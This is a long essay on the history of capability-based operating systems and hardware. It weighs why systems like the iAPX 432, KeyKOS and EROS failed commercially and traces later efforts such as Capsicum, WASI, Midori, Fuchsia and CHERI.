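| B2 | Structured protection | 6 |
| B1 | Labeled security protection | 28 |
| C2 | Controlled access protection | 32 |
| C1 | Discretionary security protection | 1 |

In the C classes, a file's owner decides who may use it. From B1 upwards, the system also compares the file's secrecy label with the user's clearance, and the owner cannot override the result. Officials expected manufacturers to earn C2 quickly, treat B1 as "training wheels", and then build the systems the officials wanted, at B2 and above. Only 15 of the 76 evaluations reached B2 or higher, and the 76 include repeated evaluations of the same products.

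IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, a Unix for personal computers, then gave it to a security company instead of continuing to sell it. Digital designed a security kernel for the VAX that aimed at the higher A1 rating. It ran Digital's existing operating systems in virtual machines, each of which behaved like a separate VAX. Digital cancelled the kernel in 1990 because, Lipner writes, the market was insufficient. The kernel was not a capability system, and its customers could have kept most of their software, so neither the capability model nor the loss of existing software explains the decision.

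Strong security also failed to win the market for Multics, the time-sharing system that introduced full access control lists. Multics earned a B2 rating, and Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, judged it more secure than the systems in use when they wrote, but its manufacturer had stopped developing it in the mid-1980s.

The Orange Book ratings are an imperfect measure of the demand for least authority because they mostly measured demand for military secrecy rules, which ordinary companies had little use for. Even the Navy found a message system built on those rules almost unusable. A business that didn't want secrecy labels might still have wanted to stop a card game from reading its accounts, but the Orange Book had no class for systems that offered only that kind of protection.

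The government's efforts may also have worked against capabilities. Its 1987 policy, with the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Most major manufacturers then sought C2 ratings for their standard products, which used access lists. Lipner describes a manufacturer whose system controlled access in a "capability-like" way. The evaluators would not accept it until the company built a tool to report access rights in a form they found satisfactory. IBM changed the pointers in AS/400 customers' programs to get a C2 rating.

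#### What people pay for

Butler Lampson, one of the architects of CAL-TSS, wrote about the demand for security several times. In *Computer Security in the Real World* (2004), he argues that because security is expensive to set up and a nuisance to use, people judge from experience how little of it they can get away with. They had suffered little damage, so they bought little security. In *Usable Security* (2009), he adds that people who ignore or work around security measures are "probably doing the right thing", given how hard the measures are to use.

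In his 2015 conference talk *Perspectives on Security*, Lampson pointed out that a secure system usually does less than its competitors, because securing it takes time and leaves it with older features. Buyers can see the missing features at once, but they can't see the attacks that protection prevented or easily tell a secure system from one whose seller merely calls it secure.

These arguments apply less well to capabilities than to passwords or secrecy labels. When a user chooses a file in a dialog, that choice can also grant the program a capability for the file, so protection need not add a step. But this requires programs to receive files this way, and the systems Lampson's readers used mostly did not work like that.

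In *The Rise of Worse is Better* (1991), the Lisp programmer Richard Gabriel argued that Unix succeeded because its designers valued a simple implementation more than a simple or fully correct interface. For example, when something interrupts a program's request to the Unix kernel, the kernel can abandon the request and report an error, and the program has to try again. This makes the kernel simpler but every careful program a little more complicated. Such a system is ready sooner and runs on modest machines, so people adopt it and then have a reason to improve it.

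Unix's file protection fits Gabriel's description. The kernel checks a user ID against a few permission bits and leaves programs like Tymshare's compiler to determine whose authority they are using. Gabriel's argument explains how Unix could get an early lead without offering better protection. It explains less well why Unix and Windows kept their users in the 1990s, when both had grown large and complicated.

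### Complexity

Some engineers concluded from the 432 that capability machines were too complex to build well. *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures*, the last chapter of Levy's 1984 survey, ranks the 432 and the System/38 among the most complex computer designs in existence. It warns that high-level operations are hard to correct once they are built into hardware, a risk already shown by the bugs in the 432's first release.

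Complexity hurt particular products, especially those released too early, but it does not distinguish capability systems from the ones that replaced them. Plessey's machine was fairly simple, and EROS's kernel was small. The System/38 was complicated, but customers bought it because IBM hid the complexity behind menus and a database. The x86 processors that beat the 432 also became very complicated, as Intel added features while keeping the old instructions.

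### Whether the model was flawed

The remaining explanation is that capabilities lacked functions that a security system needs. Critics said that an owner could not revoke access, that the system could not stop programs from passing it on, and that nobody could find out who had it.

Defenders of capabilities also had to answer the objection that they offer nothing new, since access lists and C-lists are just the columns and rows of one access matrix. Miller and colleagues reply that a matrix records access at one moment, while a system also needs rules for changing it. Under access lists, permission to change an entry usually comes with control of the object's whole list. A program in a capability system changes only its own C-list, by receiving, copying or dropping capabilities. Two systems can therefore start with identical matrices but allow different changes to them.

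#### Revocation

Suppose Ann has given Ben a capability for a file and now wants to withdraw it. Giving him a weaker one would not help, because he would still have the first.

Redell considers several repairs. Ann could search Ben's domain for the capability, but his programs might move it during the search, and he would have to give her complete control over them. The system could mark the capability as uncopyable, but then Ben could not even pass it to a procedure as an argument. Ann could change the file's identifier, but this would make every existing capability for the file useless and cut off everyone else using it.

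His solution, the link, is the intermediary object that became the standard remedy. Ann gives out capabilities for links and keeps the one for the file:

1. Ann creates one link for Ben and another for Dan.
2. Ben wants to share the file with Carl, so he creates a link that leads to his own, and gives Carl a capability for it.
3. If Ben empties Carl's link, Carl loses access, but Ben does not.
4. If Ann empties Ben's link, both Ben and Carl lose access. Dan can still use the file.

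Ann doesn't have to know that Carl exists. Carl's name could be removed from an access list, but only if Ben had asked someone to add it or had been able to edit the list himself.

Redell reduced the extra work at each access by having the system follow the links, without calling a program at each link. Karger argued that a processor could also remember where a chain of links led, so most accesses would take no extra time. KeyKOS and EROS used this technique.

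The objection was therefore wrong about the capability model, though it did apply to many of the machines. Levy found that only one system in his survey, the System/38, had seriously supported revocation. He thought the other systems' designers had probably worried too little about the security problems that easy copying caused.

#### Confinement

In 1984 W. E. Boebert argued that an ordinary capability system could not enforce military secrecy rules. Under these rules, a program must not read anything above its own level or write anything below it. Miller and colleagues reconstruct his argument with two programs and two segments. Here Ann's program and the Low segment are at the lower level, and Ben's program and the High segment are at the upper one:

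1. The system gives Ann's program a capability to write to Low, which the rules allow.
2. Her program stores a copy of that capability in Low.
3. Ben's program may read Low, so it reads the segment and obtains the capability.
4. Ben's program reads a secret in High and uses the capability to write it to Low, where Ann's program can read it.

The rules allow every step, yet the secret has moved to a lower security level. Miller and colleagues accept this conclusion for systems in which a capability can go anywhere data can. For example, some systems use long secret numbers as capabilities, and programs can copy these like any other number.

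Most of the machines in this history kept data and capabilities apart. System 250, designed more than ten years before Boebert's paper, had one right for reading data and another for reading capabilities. If the system gives Ben's program only the right to read data in Low, step 3 fails because the program cannot load a capability from there. The same restriction applies in the other direction, so no capability passes between levels. Miller and colleagues cite a formal proof that any capability system with separate controls on data and capabilities can enforce the secrecy rules.

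Miller and Shapiro suggest that earlier analyses had seemed to prove the opposite because they covered only who held which capability and left out how the objects behaved. When Ann empties Ben's link, for example, Ben still holds the same capability, but it no longer does anything.

Karger began as a supporter of access lists. In 1981 Maurice Wilkes introduced him to Andrew Herbert, who had redesigned CAP's protection. Karger and Herbert agreed when they met that conventional capability systems had serious weaknesses that a new design could fix. Karger's design, SCAP, required a program to hold a capability, but the capability alone did not grant access. When a program first used one, the processor called a small trusted kernel, which compared the secrecy levels of the program and the object. The processor remembered the result, so later accesses needed no further check.

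Karger gives the example of a program that analyses missile trajectories and contains a capability to read and write a file with a low security level. When someone runs it on secret data, the kernel lets it read that file but not write to it. The program can keep running unless it tries to write to the file. He thought this better than Hydra's confinement, which would have stopped a text editor from saving even where the secrecy rules allowed it.

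Unlike an ordinary system with access lists, such a hybrid still prevents a program from reaching a file just by naming it, because the additional check can only reduce what a capability allows. On the AS/400, by contrast, a customer's program can turn a name into a pointer and rely on the user's authority.

Karger also notes that in a general system where owners can hand out access freely, no procedure can always determine whether a program might eventually leak that access. This holds for access lists as well as capabilities, since a Trojan horse can change a list as easily as it can copy a capability. He still considers lists a more natural place to add secrecy rules, because the system already checks them before granting access.

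Some doubted that the defenders had settled these disputes. On a cryptography mailing list in 2015, Jerry Leichter complained that when critics named something capabilities could not do, Miller and colleagues answered with an extension to the model and a new implementation. Peter Gutmann objected that careful examples and theoretical solutions could "demolish" almost any criticism, and compared Miller and colleagues to imaginary authors defending monorails or communism.

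Leichter has a point about history, since most buyers and researchers in 1984 would have seen systems without good revocation. But Redell's links were nearly 30 years old when Miller and colleagues defended them. KeyKOS is also a partial answer to Gutmann's complaint, because it offered revocation and confinement in a working commercial product.

#### Knowing who has access

The third objection has the weakest answer. An administrator can look at a file's access list to see which users may open it. Levy thought this was hard to find out on most capability systems except the System/38. A company needs this information when an employee leaves or an auditor asks who can see the payroll.

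An access list only partly shows who can use an object, since it names users and not their programs. It also doesn't show whether someone on the list passes the contents to others. Capability systems can reduce uncertainty about who has access by requiring people to share through links or directories that keep records. Karger's design could also check an access list along with the secrecy levels, which would limit who could use an object wherever the capabilities had gone. But someone has to design and build these tools, while an access list provides a readable answer from the start.

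This objection had practical consequences, since it was what the Orange Book evaluators raised against the "capability-like" system.

### What Levy and Lampson concluded

At the end of his 1984 survey, Levy wrote that there was probably no inherent reason for capability systems to be slower than conventional ones, and he expected more of them to reach the market. He wrote that their success would depend on whether programmers adopted object-based programming, in which each kind of data comes with the operations that may act on it.

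Programmers did adopt object-oriented programming, through languages such as C++ and Java. This did not lead to wider use of capability machines because, as Levy himself had noted, specialised languages could support objects on conventional computers. A compiler could stop most programmers from accessing an object's internal data by mistake, without new hardware. Capability hardware would also have protected objects from faulty or hostile code written in other languages, but few buyers were asking for this.

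Levy had grouped capabilities with objects, but Lampson later judged them separately. In *Computer Systems Research* (Lampson 1998), a talk given at Oxford and repeated the next year, he named capabilities among promising ideas that "have not worked out". In the 1999 slides, he sorted ideas into three groups, with objects under "yes" and capabilities under "no (not yet?)".

| Yes | Maybe | No (not yet?) |
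|---|---|---|
| Virtual memory | Parallelism | Capabilities |
| Packet networks | RISC | Formal methods |
| Objects | Garbage collection | Distributed computing |
| The Web | Reuse of software | Security |

These are a selection from his entries. In *Gold and Fool's Gold*, Lampson (2006) revised the list, keeping capabilities in the same category and moving RISC from "maybe" to "no". RISC processors already ran most mobile phones in 2006 and later spread to laptops and servers, so a "no" on the list described the market as he saw it and did not mean that an idea could never work.

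By 2015 Lampson was listing capabilities under "failed", except for short-term use. He defined an idea that worked as one that had "gotten wide adoption". His examples of successful short-term use were file descriptors in Unix and objects in programming languages. For long-term decisions he preferred access lists, because they show who can use something.

KeyKOS kept capabilities for years at a time, so the long-term use that Lampson rejected was possible, though not popular. He was hardly more satisfied with the alternative. In the same talk, he concluded from 40 years of experience that access control in general "doesn't work", because it stops people from doing their jobs and they respond by loosening it too much.

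Neumann and Watson (2010) agreed in *Capabilities Revisited* that general-purpose computing had made relatively little use of capabilities, and they took this as a reason for new research.

### The cases compared

The table sets the explanations against the main systems. "Not tested" means that the project never put the question to buyers or users.

| System | Slow? | Old software a barrier? | Buyers indifferent to its protection? | Too complex? | Held back by the model? | Outcome |
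|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAL-TSS | yes | no | not tested | yes | no | closed in 1972 |
| System 250 | no figures | not tested | no | no | no | sold; end unexplained |
| CAP | not for calls | not tested | not tested | partly | no | research only |
| Hydra | yes | not tested | not tested | yes | no | closed in 1980 |
| iAPX 432 | yes | yes | unclear | yes | no | discontinued in 1986 |
| BiiN | no figures | no | unclear | unclear | no | closed in 1989 |
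| System/38 and AS/400 | no figures | no | probably | no, despite its complexity | yes | sold; customers' pointers lost their rights |
| KeyKOS | no | partly | unclear | no | no | company failed in 1991 |
| EROS | no | yes | not tested | no | no | never in everyday use |

An explanation is necessary if it applies to every system that failed, and sufficient if none of the systems it applies to succeeded. Because there are so few cases, each affected by its own chance events, it is easier to rule out an explanation with this test than to prove one.

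Capability systems could fail without being slow, since KeyKOS and EROS were fast and did not spread. Slowness might be enough to make one fail, but the 432 is the only slow system that a company tried to sell widely, and it also had bugs and little software. Complexity did not always cause failure, since the System/38 was complex and sold, and it was not necessary for failure either, since EROS was small and did not spread.

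A flawed model is neither necessary nor sufficient for commercial failure. But it is the best explanation for IBM's decision to remove access rights from customers' pointers on a machine that was already selling.

Incompatibility with existing software doesn't explain every failure, because BiiN could run Unix programs and still closed. A lack of existing software also didn't guarantee failure, because Plessey's customers needed new programs anyway and IBM supplied much of what its customers needed.

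Weak demand for protection comes closest to being a necessary condition for ambient authority's success. Plessey's customers valued protection, but mainly for containing faults, and Tymshare's customers wanted it while they were sharing computers. No general-purpose system in the table kept a large market because of its protection. But weak demand is not a sufficient condition, since IBM's customers bought the System/38, a capability machine, for its database and business software.

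Weak demand and the cost of rewriting programs together explain more than either does alone. A buyer who moved to a capability system paid for the change immediately but gained little protection until developers had rewritten the programs, and developers had no reason to rewrite them until there were more buyers. A capability system could attract those buyers early only by offering some other immediate benefit, as IBM's did.

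KeyKOS is the hardest case for this account. It had selling points besides access control, such as fast transactions and quick recovery from power failures. It was also one small company's product, and small software companies often fail for reasons unrelated to how their products control access.

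## Capabilities added to existing software, 2009 to 2026

To use the capabilities in KeyKOS or EROS, developers had to move to a new operating system. In 2010 *Capsicum*, a paper by Watson, Anderson and colleagues at the University of Cambridge and Google, described how they had added capabilities to FreeBSD, a free version of Unix. A developer could convert one program to use them, and everything else on the computer would run as before.

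### File descriptors with rights

Capsicum builds on Unix's file descriptors, which were already close to capabilities but allowed too much. A program that had opened a file only for reading could still use the descriptor to change the file's permissions. It could also ask the kernel to open any other file by name, whatever descriptors it held.

Capsicum restricts a file descriptor by wrapping it in a capability that lists the permitted operations, chosen from about 60 rights. A program can make a weaker capability from one it holds, but never a stronger one.

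A program enters capability mode by calling `cap_enter`, and neither it nor any process it starts can leave. From then on, the kernel refuses requests that use system-wide names, such as file paths, process numbers and network addresses. The `cat` command in Miller and Shapiro's comparison could enter capability mode as soon as it started and still copy the file, because the shell opens both files before starting `cat`.

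A program in capability mode can open new files only through a directory it already has open. If descriptor 4 refers to `/lib`, the program can use it to open `libc.so.7`, but not `../etc/passwd`. The kernel rejects every path containing `..`, even one that would stay inside `/lib`, because two cooperating programs could rearrange the directories during the check and reach files outside `/lib`.

### Converting tcpdump

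Network administrators use tcpdump to print the traffic passing through a computer. It has to interpret packets that anyone might have sent, and the code that does this had a long history of security holes. Watson and colleagues converted it by adding two lines:

1. tcpdump starts with the user's full authority. It prepares the user's filter and opens the device that captures packets.
2. Just before the main loop, the new lines call `cap_enter` and report an error if the call fails.
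3. The loop reads packets through the descriptor it already has and prints them.

An attacker might still take over tcpdump with a malicious packet, but could no longer use it to open the user's files or connect to another computer.

When the team inspected the converted program, they found that it still had unrestricted use of the terminal, so an attacker could have read what the user typed. The team added six more lines to limit the descriptors for input and output. The conversion had also broken tcpdump's ability to look up the names that belong to numeric network addresses. The standard library doesn't open the configuration file for this until the first lookup, and by then tcpdump was in capability mode, so the kernel blocked it from opening the file. The team switched to a library that sends lookups to a separate service.

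Many libraries open files only when they need them, so reading a program's own code may not reveal everything it uses. Watson and colleagues often had to run a program and see what failed.

They also converted the following programs:

| Program | Purpose | Lines added | Measured slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| tcpdump | prints network traffic | 2, plus 6 to limit descriptors | none detectable |
| dhclient | obtains a network address | 2 | none detectable |
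| gzip | compresses files | 409 | 2.37 ms each time it starts |
| Chromium | web browser | about 100 | not reported |

Each operation on a wrapped descriptor took about 0.06 microseconds longer, which made reading 10,000 bytes 4 percent slower.

gzip needed more work because the team split it into two processes. One keeps the user's authority and opens the files. It passes their descriptors to the other, which compresses the data in capability mode. The new version at first seemed faster than the original, until the team discovered that they had forgotten to pass on the compression level. The compiler could not detect the mistake, because each process had its own valid copy of the setting. Watson and colleagues called this kind of programming difficulty the largest problem with their approach.

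Chromium was easy to adapt to Capsicum because its developers had already divided it into processes with different privileges. Its Windows sandbox, the restricted environment for code that handles web pages, took 22,350 lines of code. Comparing Capsicum only with that version overstates its advantage, since a version for SELinux, which enforces centrally written access rules on Linux, took only 200. But the SELinux rules let the browser's riskiest processes read every file in `/etc`, and the Windows sandbox did not block network connections.

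FreeBSD included Capsicum as an experimental feature in version 9 and turned it on by default in version 10, released in 2014. Several of FreeBSD's own utilities now use it, including tcpdump and dhclient. It has spread much less beyond FreeBSD. A Google engineer adapted it for Linux, but the Linux developers never merged it. In 2020 they did add a way to block paths that lead outside a chosen directory when opening files.

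Linux developers restrict programs more often with seccomp, which filters a program's requests to the kernel, than with Capsicum. *Not quite a piece of CHERI-cake* (Alhindi and Hallett, 2025) cites an earlier study in which difficulties with seccomp sometimes led developers to build sandboxes that did not work. Capsicum is therefore hard to use partly because any existing program is hard to divide up.

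### CloudABI

A Capsicum program has the user's full authority until it calls `cap_enter`, and developers discover a forbidden request only when it fails. CloudABI, which the FreeBSD developer Ed Schouten began in 2015, avoids both weaknesses. Nuxi's *Crate cloudabi* describes it as POSIX with capabilities added and everything incompatible with them removed, which left 49 system calls.

*Whats Going on With CloudABI?* (Schouten, 2017) describes a small web server. The user writes a configuration file that specifies a network socket on port 8080 and the text of a web page. A launcher opens the socket and passes it and the text to the server at startup. The server runs in a sandbox from its first instruction, so an attacker who took it over would get only the socket.

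CloudABI also made programs easier to convert, because any call it had removed caused an error at compile time. When Schouten's group converted LevelDB, a database library used at Google, these errors identified the one class that handled files. The group changed that class to work within a directory that the program receives when it starts. A lead developer of Bitcoin converted Bitcoin's main program, and Schouten and a volunteer converted the Python interpreter.

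FreeBSD 11 supported CloudABI, but Linux did not accept Schouten's patches, so Linux users had to install a modified kernel. Schouten wrote an emulator so that people could at least try CloudABI on an unmodified system. He acknowledged that Capsicum was easier than CloudABI to fit into conventional Unix programs, which are seldom written to receive everything they use at startup.

In a closing notice, Nuxi, the company behind CloudABI, called it "an awesome experiment" that was never adopted widely enough to be sustainable. Maintenance ended in 2020, and FreeBSD dropped the package in November 2024, according to FreshPorts' *cloudabi* (2016), an entry in a catalogue of FreeBSD software. CloudABI was easier to adopt than EROS because it ran beside ordinary programs, but developers still had to convert each program, and most users lacked a suitable kernel.

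### WASI

Nuxi's notice recommends the WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) to anyone who likes CloudABI's ideas. WebAssembly is a set of instructions for an imaginary processor. Browsers and other programs translate them for the real one, so the same code runs on many kinds of computer. The code cannot read memory outside its own area or call the operating system directly, so it can affect the outside world only through functions its host program supplies.

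Browsers already supplied such functions, but no standard set existed for use outside browsers. In *Standardizing WASI* (2019), Mozilla announced an effort to create one. The documentation for Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly, describes WASI as "directly derived from CloudABI".

Suppose Ann downloads a program that shrinks photographs, and runs it with access to her `photos` directory:

1. Wasmtime opens `photos` and gives the program a handle for it, a number that means nothing outside that program.
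2. The program calls the usual C function to open `photos/cat.jpg`.
3. The C library, which the developer compiled into the program, finds that the name begins with `photos`. It turns the request into "open `cat.jpg` in the directory with this handle".
4. Wasmtime checks that the path stays inside the directory and opens the file.

WASI's library lets programs open files by name, so developers can recompile much of their existing code without changing how it opens files. The library holds handles only for the directories the user has granted. If the program asks for a file in Ann's `mail` directory, which she has not granted, the library has no handle to use and the request fails. KeyNIX had also let Unix programs keep using names, but its keepers held a capability for the whole file system. WASI still falls short of least authority, because the program can read every photograph even if it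 needs only one, and a user in a hurry can grant the entire home directory.

WASI is in commercial use, mostly on servers. Fastly runs customers' code compiled for WASI on servers close to websites' visitors. Shopify uses WASI for small programs that let shops customise discounts and deliveries. These programs need little or no access to files, so WASI's success there is weak evidence of how well people would manage directory handles on their own computers.

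### Midori

Microsoft took the opposite approach and built a new programming language, compilers, operating system and applications. The project, Midori, began in about 2007 as a successor to Singularity, a research operating system. Joe Duffy led the groups responsible for the language and developers' tools. In *objects as secure capabilities*, Duffy (2015) recalls that some of the designers of KeyKOS and its successors were on the team.

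Midori used ordinary object references as capabilities. Its language was type-safe, so a program could not turn a number into a reference and could get one only by creating an object or receiving a reference from other code. Midori therefore needed no tags or C-lists. A program that needed a file received a `File` object when it started, and even reading the time required a `Clock` object. A caller that might later revoke access to the clock could pass the usual intermediary instead.

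The compiler had to enforce all this, so a compiler bug could break the protection, as a faulty translator could on IBM i. The language also banned mutable global variables, because one part of a program could have stored a `Filesystem` object in one for every other part to use, which would have recreated ambient authority.

Programmers needed time to adapt. Duffy describes "big bags" of capabilities that grew as programs passed them around. A stopwatch, for example, needs the clock. Its programmer could require callers to pass a `Clock` object each time they started or stopped it, or store one inside it. Storing it is more convenient, but then anyone who receives the stopwatch can also learn about the time. Code that needed 15 capabilities was awkward to write unless the programmer grouped them, and grouping them could give parts of the code more than they needed. Cook had found the same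 tendency on CAP.

Midori never went on sale, but its team finished a great deal of work. Even its web browser was entirely in safe code, according to Duffy (2015) in *a tale of three safeties*. Midori once ran all of Microsoft's natural language search service for the West Coast and Asia, according to Microsoft Research's *Operating Systems Technologies (OS Tech)*.

eWeek's *Midori Unleashed* reported in 2008 that Microsoft planned to let Midori programs run alongside Windows applications and to give customers a migration path. But Midori lacked a product. A later eWeek report, based on a journalist's unnamed sources, described it as an incubation project outside the company's commercial product groups until it moved into the main operating systems group. Duffy says the teams moved to other work between 2012 and 2014, while Windows Central's *Microsoft almost ditched Windows' spaghetti architecture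 for a cloud-based OS* puts the cancellation in 2015.

Duffy (2015) writes in *blogging about midori* that the decisions about Midori's core technology were not entirely technical or even, "sadly", entirely about business. He most regrets that the team did not release the code from the start, so that outsiders could judge it. His account identifies no technical failure, but he is defending work he helped lead. He also concedes that the team never proved Midori's security at scale, although it set up a few machines to attract attackers and knew of no successful break-in.

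### Phones restricted apps without capabilities

While these projects looked for users, phones brought a cruder restriction to billions of people. Access lists usually name users, not programs, so Android's designers treated each app as a user. Every app has its own user ID, according to lecture notes from the University of Washington. The permission checks that Unix had used to separate people now separate apps, which prevents a card game, for example, from searching the player's e-mail.

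For shared resources, such as contacts, the microphone and the phone's location, the system keeps a list of what each app may use. If Ann lets a messaging app read her contacts so that she can write to Ben, the app and any advertising code inside it can read every entry in her address book. This permission is still ambient authority, but it belongs to the app instead of the user. If the app accepts requests from other apps, one of them might trick it into using the permission, as Tymshare's customer did with the compiler.

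Prompts also work badly for fine distinctions. Duffy doubted that Microsoft would want to ask his mother whether a program could use a `Clock`. He expected a finished system to grant some capabilities automatically and combine others.

A phone's photo picker needs no separate permission prompt, because the app receives only the picture the user taps. Researchers call such a dialog a powerbox, and the University of Cambridge built one for a Unix desktop as part of its work on Capsicum. Phones now use both pickers and permission prompts, often for the same photographs.

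Apple and Google could impose sandboxes because they were starting new platforms. Apple opened its App Store in 2008, and the first Android phone went on sale that year. Neither platform had old apps that relied on being able to read any file, so developers wrote for the sandbox from the beginning.

Control over distribution also helped Google get developers to adopt new permission rules. In 2015 Android began asking users for sensitive permissions while an app was running, instead of all at once during installation. The change applied only to apps built for the new version of Android, so developers could avoid it by building for an older one. In 2018 Google's store stopped accepting new apps built for those older versions.

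Since 2012, Apple has required programs in the Mac's own store to run in a sandbox, the same kind of restriction it placed on iPhone programs. But unlike the iPhone, the Mac already had older software when the restriction began, and its owners could install programs from outside the store. Many developers of established programs sell them that way, without the sandbox.

### Fuchsia, seL4 and devices with one supplier

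Google's Fuchsia has found users under similar conditions. Google began developing it around 2016, with a new kernel called Zircon. Fuchsia's *Software isolation model* explains that a new process has only the capabilities its creator supplies.

Zircon's capabilities are called handles. As in a C-list, a program refers to a handle by a number that has meaning only within its own process. Fuchsia's *Zircon Handles* describes how the kernel records the object, the holder's rights and the process that has the handle. Suppose a music player wants to tell a display program when a song ends:

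1. The player asks the kernel to create an event, an object that one program can signal and another can wait for. It receives a handle with the full set of rights.
2. It makes a copy that allows only waiting.
3. It writes the copy to a channel, a connection between two processes. The kernel takes the copy away from the player.
4. The display program reads from the channel, and the kernel gives it the handle under a new number.

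The display program can wait for the end of the song but can't signal it. Fuchsia also has no file system visible to every program. Each program must declare the services it uses and has its own set of names. According to Google's documentation, Fuchsia "aims to have no ambient authority".

The first product to run Fuchsia was the Nest Hub, a small screen for controlling a home, in May 2021, according to PhoneArena's *Google hard at work to let Fuchsia run Android apps natively*. Google replaced the software on devices already in use, whose owners had no programs of their own to lose. *Google rolling out minor Nest Hub update* (Schoon, 2026) reported in October that all three Nest Hub models were receiving updates built on Fuchsia. Release notes from Fuchsia (2026) show that development was continuing in July. But *Hey Google, where is the next Nest Hub?* (Schoon, 2026) noted that Google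 had not released a new model in five years.

The capability kernel seL4 also runs mainly in products whose maker chooses all the software. The Chinese carmaker NIO uses it in the operating system for its electric cars, and Boeing flew it in an unmanned helicopter during a US military research programme. A manufacturer can put old software in a virtual machine on top of seL4 and rewrite only the most sensitive parts. Many phones run other kernels from the L4 family, including the one in Apple's security processor.

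Fuchsia needs software that people already use to move beyond its smart displays. OSnews' *google is bringing fuchsia os to android devices* describes two projects with this aim. Starnix runs unmodified Linux programs on Fuchsia, and microfuchsia runs Fuchsia in a virtual machine on existing devices. Linux programs will still open files by name under Starnix, so their protection will depend on how much of the system Google lets Starnix access for them.

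## CHERI: capability hardware designed to be adopted, 2010 to 2026

Capsicum limits what a whole process can do, but all the code inside that process still shares the same memory. In 2010 the University of Cambridge and the American research institute SRI International began CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), which puts capabilities inside the process. CHERI adds instructions to an existing processor design and replaces pointers, the memory addresses a program uses to refer to its data, with capabilities. The programming language, the operating system and the rest of the processor stay mostly the same.

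### Replacing only the pointer

C programs treat addresses as numbers, which older capability machines could not allow. A CHERI capability contains an ordinary address, and a program can do arithmetic on it while the rest of the capability stays the same. A loop that steps through an array by adding 1 to a pointer therefore still works. A program can also copy the address out as a plain number, but it can't turn that number back into a usable pointer. Code that needs to convert both ways must use a C type such as `intptr_t`, which has room for the whole capability.

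The compiler turns every pointer into a capability in a "pure-capability" program, but only the pointers that the programmer marks in a "hybrid" program. RISC-V International's *CHERI Ratification Plan*, which covers CHERI for the open RISC-V processor design, promises that existing compiled programs will keep running unchanged. Their owners can recompile them later to get the protection.

The Cambridge group built CheriBSD, a version of FreeBSD that runs on CHERI processors. Faily (2025) reports in *Biting the CHERI bullet* that developers had ported several thousand software packages to it, including a complete desktop. EROS never had a comparable range of software.

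### Inside a 128-bit capability

On a 64-bit processor, a capability takes up 128 bits, twice as much as an ordinary pointer. These are the parts in Cambridge's research version for RISC-V:

| Part | Bits | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Address | 64 | where the pointer currently points |
| Bounds | 27 | the first and last addresses it may reach |
| Object type | 18 | whether the capability is "sealed", and with what type |
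| Permissions | 16 | read, write, run as code, load capabilities and so on |
| Other | 3 | a mode flag and spare bits |
| Tag | 1, stored separately | whether the capability is genuine |

Two 64-bit limits would not fit in 27 bits, so the format compresses them. It keeps a limited number of significant digits and takes the missing leading digits from the address. Objects smaller than 4,096 bytes get exact bounds. An object of a million bytes must begin and end at multiples of 1,024, so the memory allocator adds padding.

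The tag works as it did on IBM's System/38, except that one tag covers a 16-byte block. A CHERI processor stops any machine code from forging a capability, so it does not need IBM i's trusted translator. The processor starts up with capabilities for all of memory, and software derives every other capability from these. A derived capability can never have wider bounds or more permissions than the one it came from.

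A CHERI capability contains the address of the memory it refers to, as on the Chicago machine, so CHERI needs no central table of objects. But the address is virtual, and the ordinary page table translates it, so the operating system can move a page in physical memory without changing any capabilities.

### Overflowing a 16-byte buffer

Microsoft traces about 70 percent of its reported vulnerabilities each year to memory-safety errors, according to Intel's *Software Robustness When AI Finds the Bugs* (2026). A program is memory-safe if it can use only memory it has allocated and not yet freed, and only within the limits of each object. The classic error is writing past the end of a buffer.

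Suppose a program sets aside 16 bytes for a user's name, at addresses 4096 to 4111. The next byte, at 4112, records whether the user is an administrator. An attacker enters a name of 17 characters, and the program forgets to check its length. On a conventional processor, the last character overwrites the administrator setting. On a CHERI processor, this happens:

1. The allocator returns a capability with the address 4096, bounds that cover the 16 bytes, and permission to read and write.
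2. The program copies the name one character at a time, adding 1 to the address after each. The bounds do not change.
3. The first 16 characters fit.
4. The program tries to write the 17th character at 4112. The address is outside the bounds, so the processor blocks the write and interrupts the program.
5. The operating system normally ends the program, unless its developer has written code to handle the error.

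System 250 caught the same kind of mistake, which EROS's page-level protection would have missed. Stopping the program protects the data but may interrupt a service. Faily warns that the interruption could itself be dangerous in a safety-critical system.

The protection also assumes that the hardware works correctly. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (Schreyer, 2026) shows in an emulator that only one or two precisely targeted hardware faults, such as a flipped bit in a capability's bounds, can defeat it. CHERI's designers exclude physical attacks from what they promise to stop, and Schreyer notes that an attacker still has to do more than on an unprotected machine.

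### Memory that a program has freed

Bounds do not stop a program from using memory it has already freed. Suppose it frees the 16-byte buffer, and the allocator reuses those bytes for a password. A leftover copy of the old capability still has valid bounds and a valid tag, so the program could use it to read the password.

CHERI also has the revocation problem. A CHERI capability points directly to memory rather than going through one of Redell's links. This keeps each access fast, but to revoke a capability, the system must first find every copy of it.

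CheriBSD does this with a method called Cornucopia. When a program frees memory, the allocator puts that memory in quarantine instead of reusing it. Once enough has built up, the kernel searches the program's memory and clears the tag of every capability that points to quarantined memory. The allocator can then reuse the quarantined memory. The program can still use an old capability by mistake until the kernel clears its tag, but it can't reach new data with it.

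Gülmez, Sturm and colleagues (2026), in *PICASSO*, a project by Ericsson and several universities including Cambridge, reduced the searching by adding a small table. It works like this:

1. When a program allocates a buffer, the allocator picks an unused number, say 812, and stores it in the capability's object-type field. It also sets bit 812 in the table to "valid".
2. Every copy of the capability contains the same number.
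3. When the program frees the buffer, the allocator changes bit 812 to "invalid". It can reuse the memory immediately, under another number.
4. If the program uses a leftover copy, the processor checks bit 812 and blocks the access.
5. When the numbers have nearly run out, the kernel searches memory for old capabilities and clears their tags, so that the allocator can use their numbers again.

The team extended the field from 18 bits to 21, which allows about 2.1 million numbers. At one bit each, the table takes up 256 kilobytes per process. The team compared PICASSO with Cornucopia on a CHERI processor that they ran on a reprogrammable chip:

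| Test | Cornucopia | PICASSO |
|---|---|---|
| Average slowdown on standard test programs (SPEC) | 11% | 5% |
| Slowdown on the worst of these | 268% | 38% |
| Average extra memory on these programs | 34% | 8% |
| Average slowdown of the SQLite database | 11% | 8% |
| Transactions per second lost by the PostgreSQL database | 23.1% | 6.2% |

The worst program allocated memory about 130 million times. Cornucopia searched memory 2,792 times while it ran, and PICASSO 76 times.

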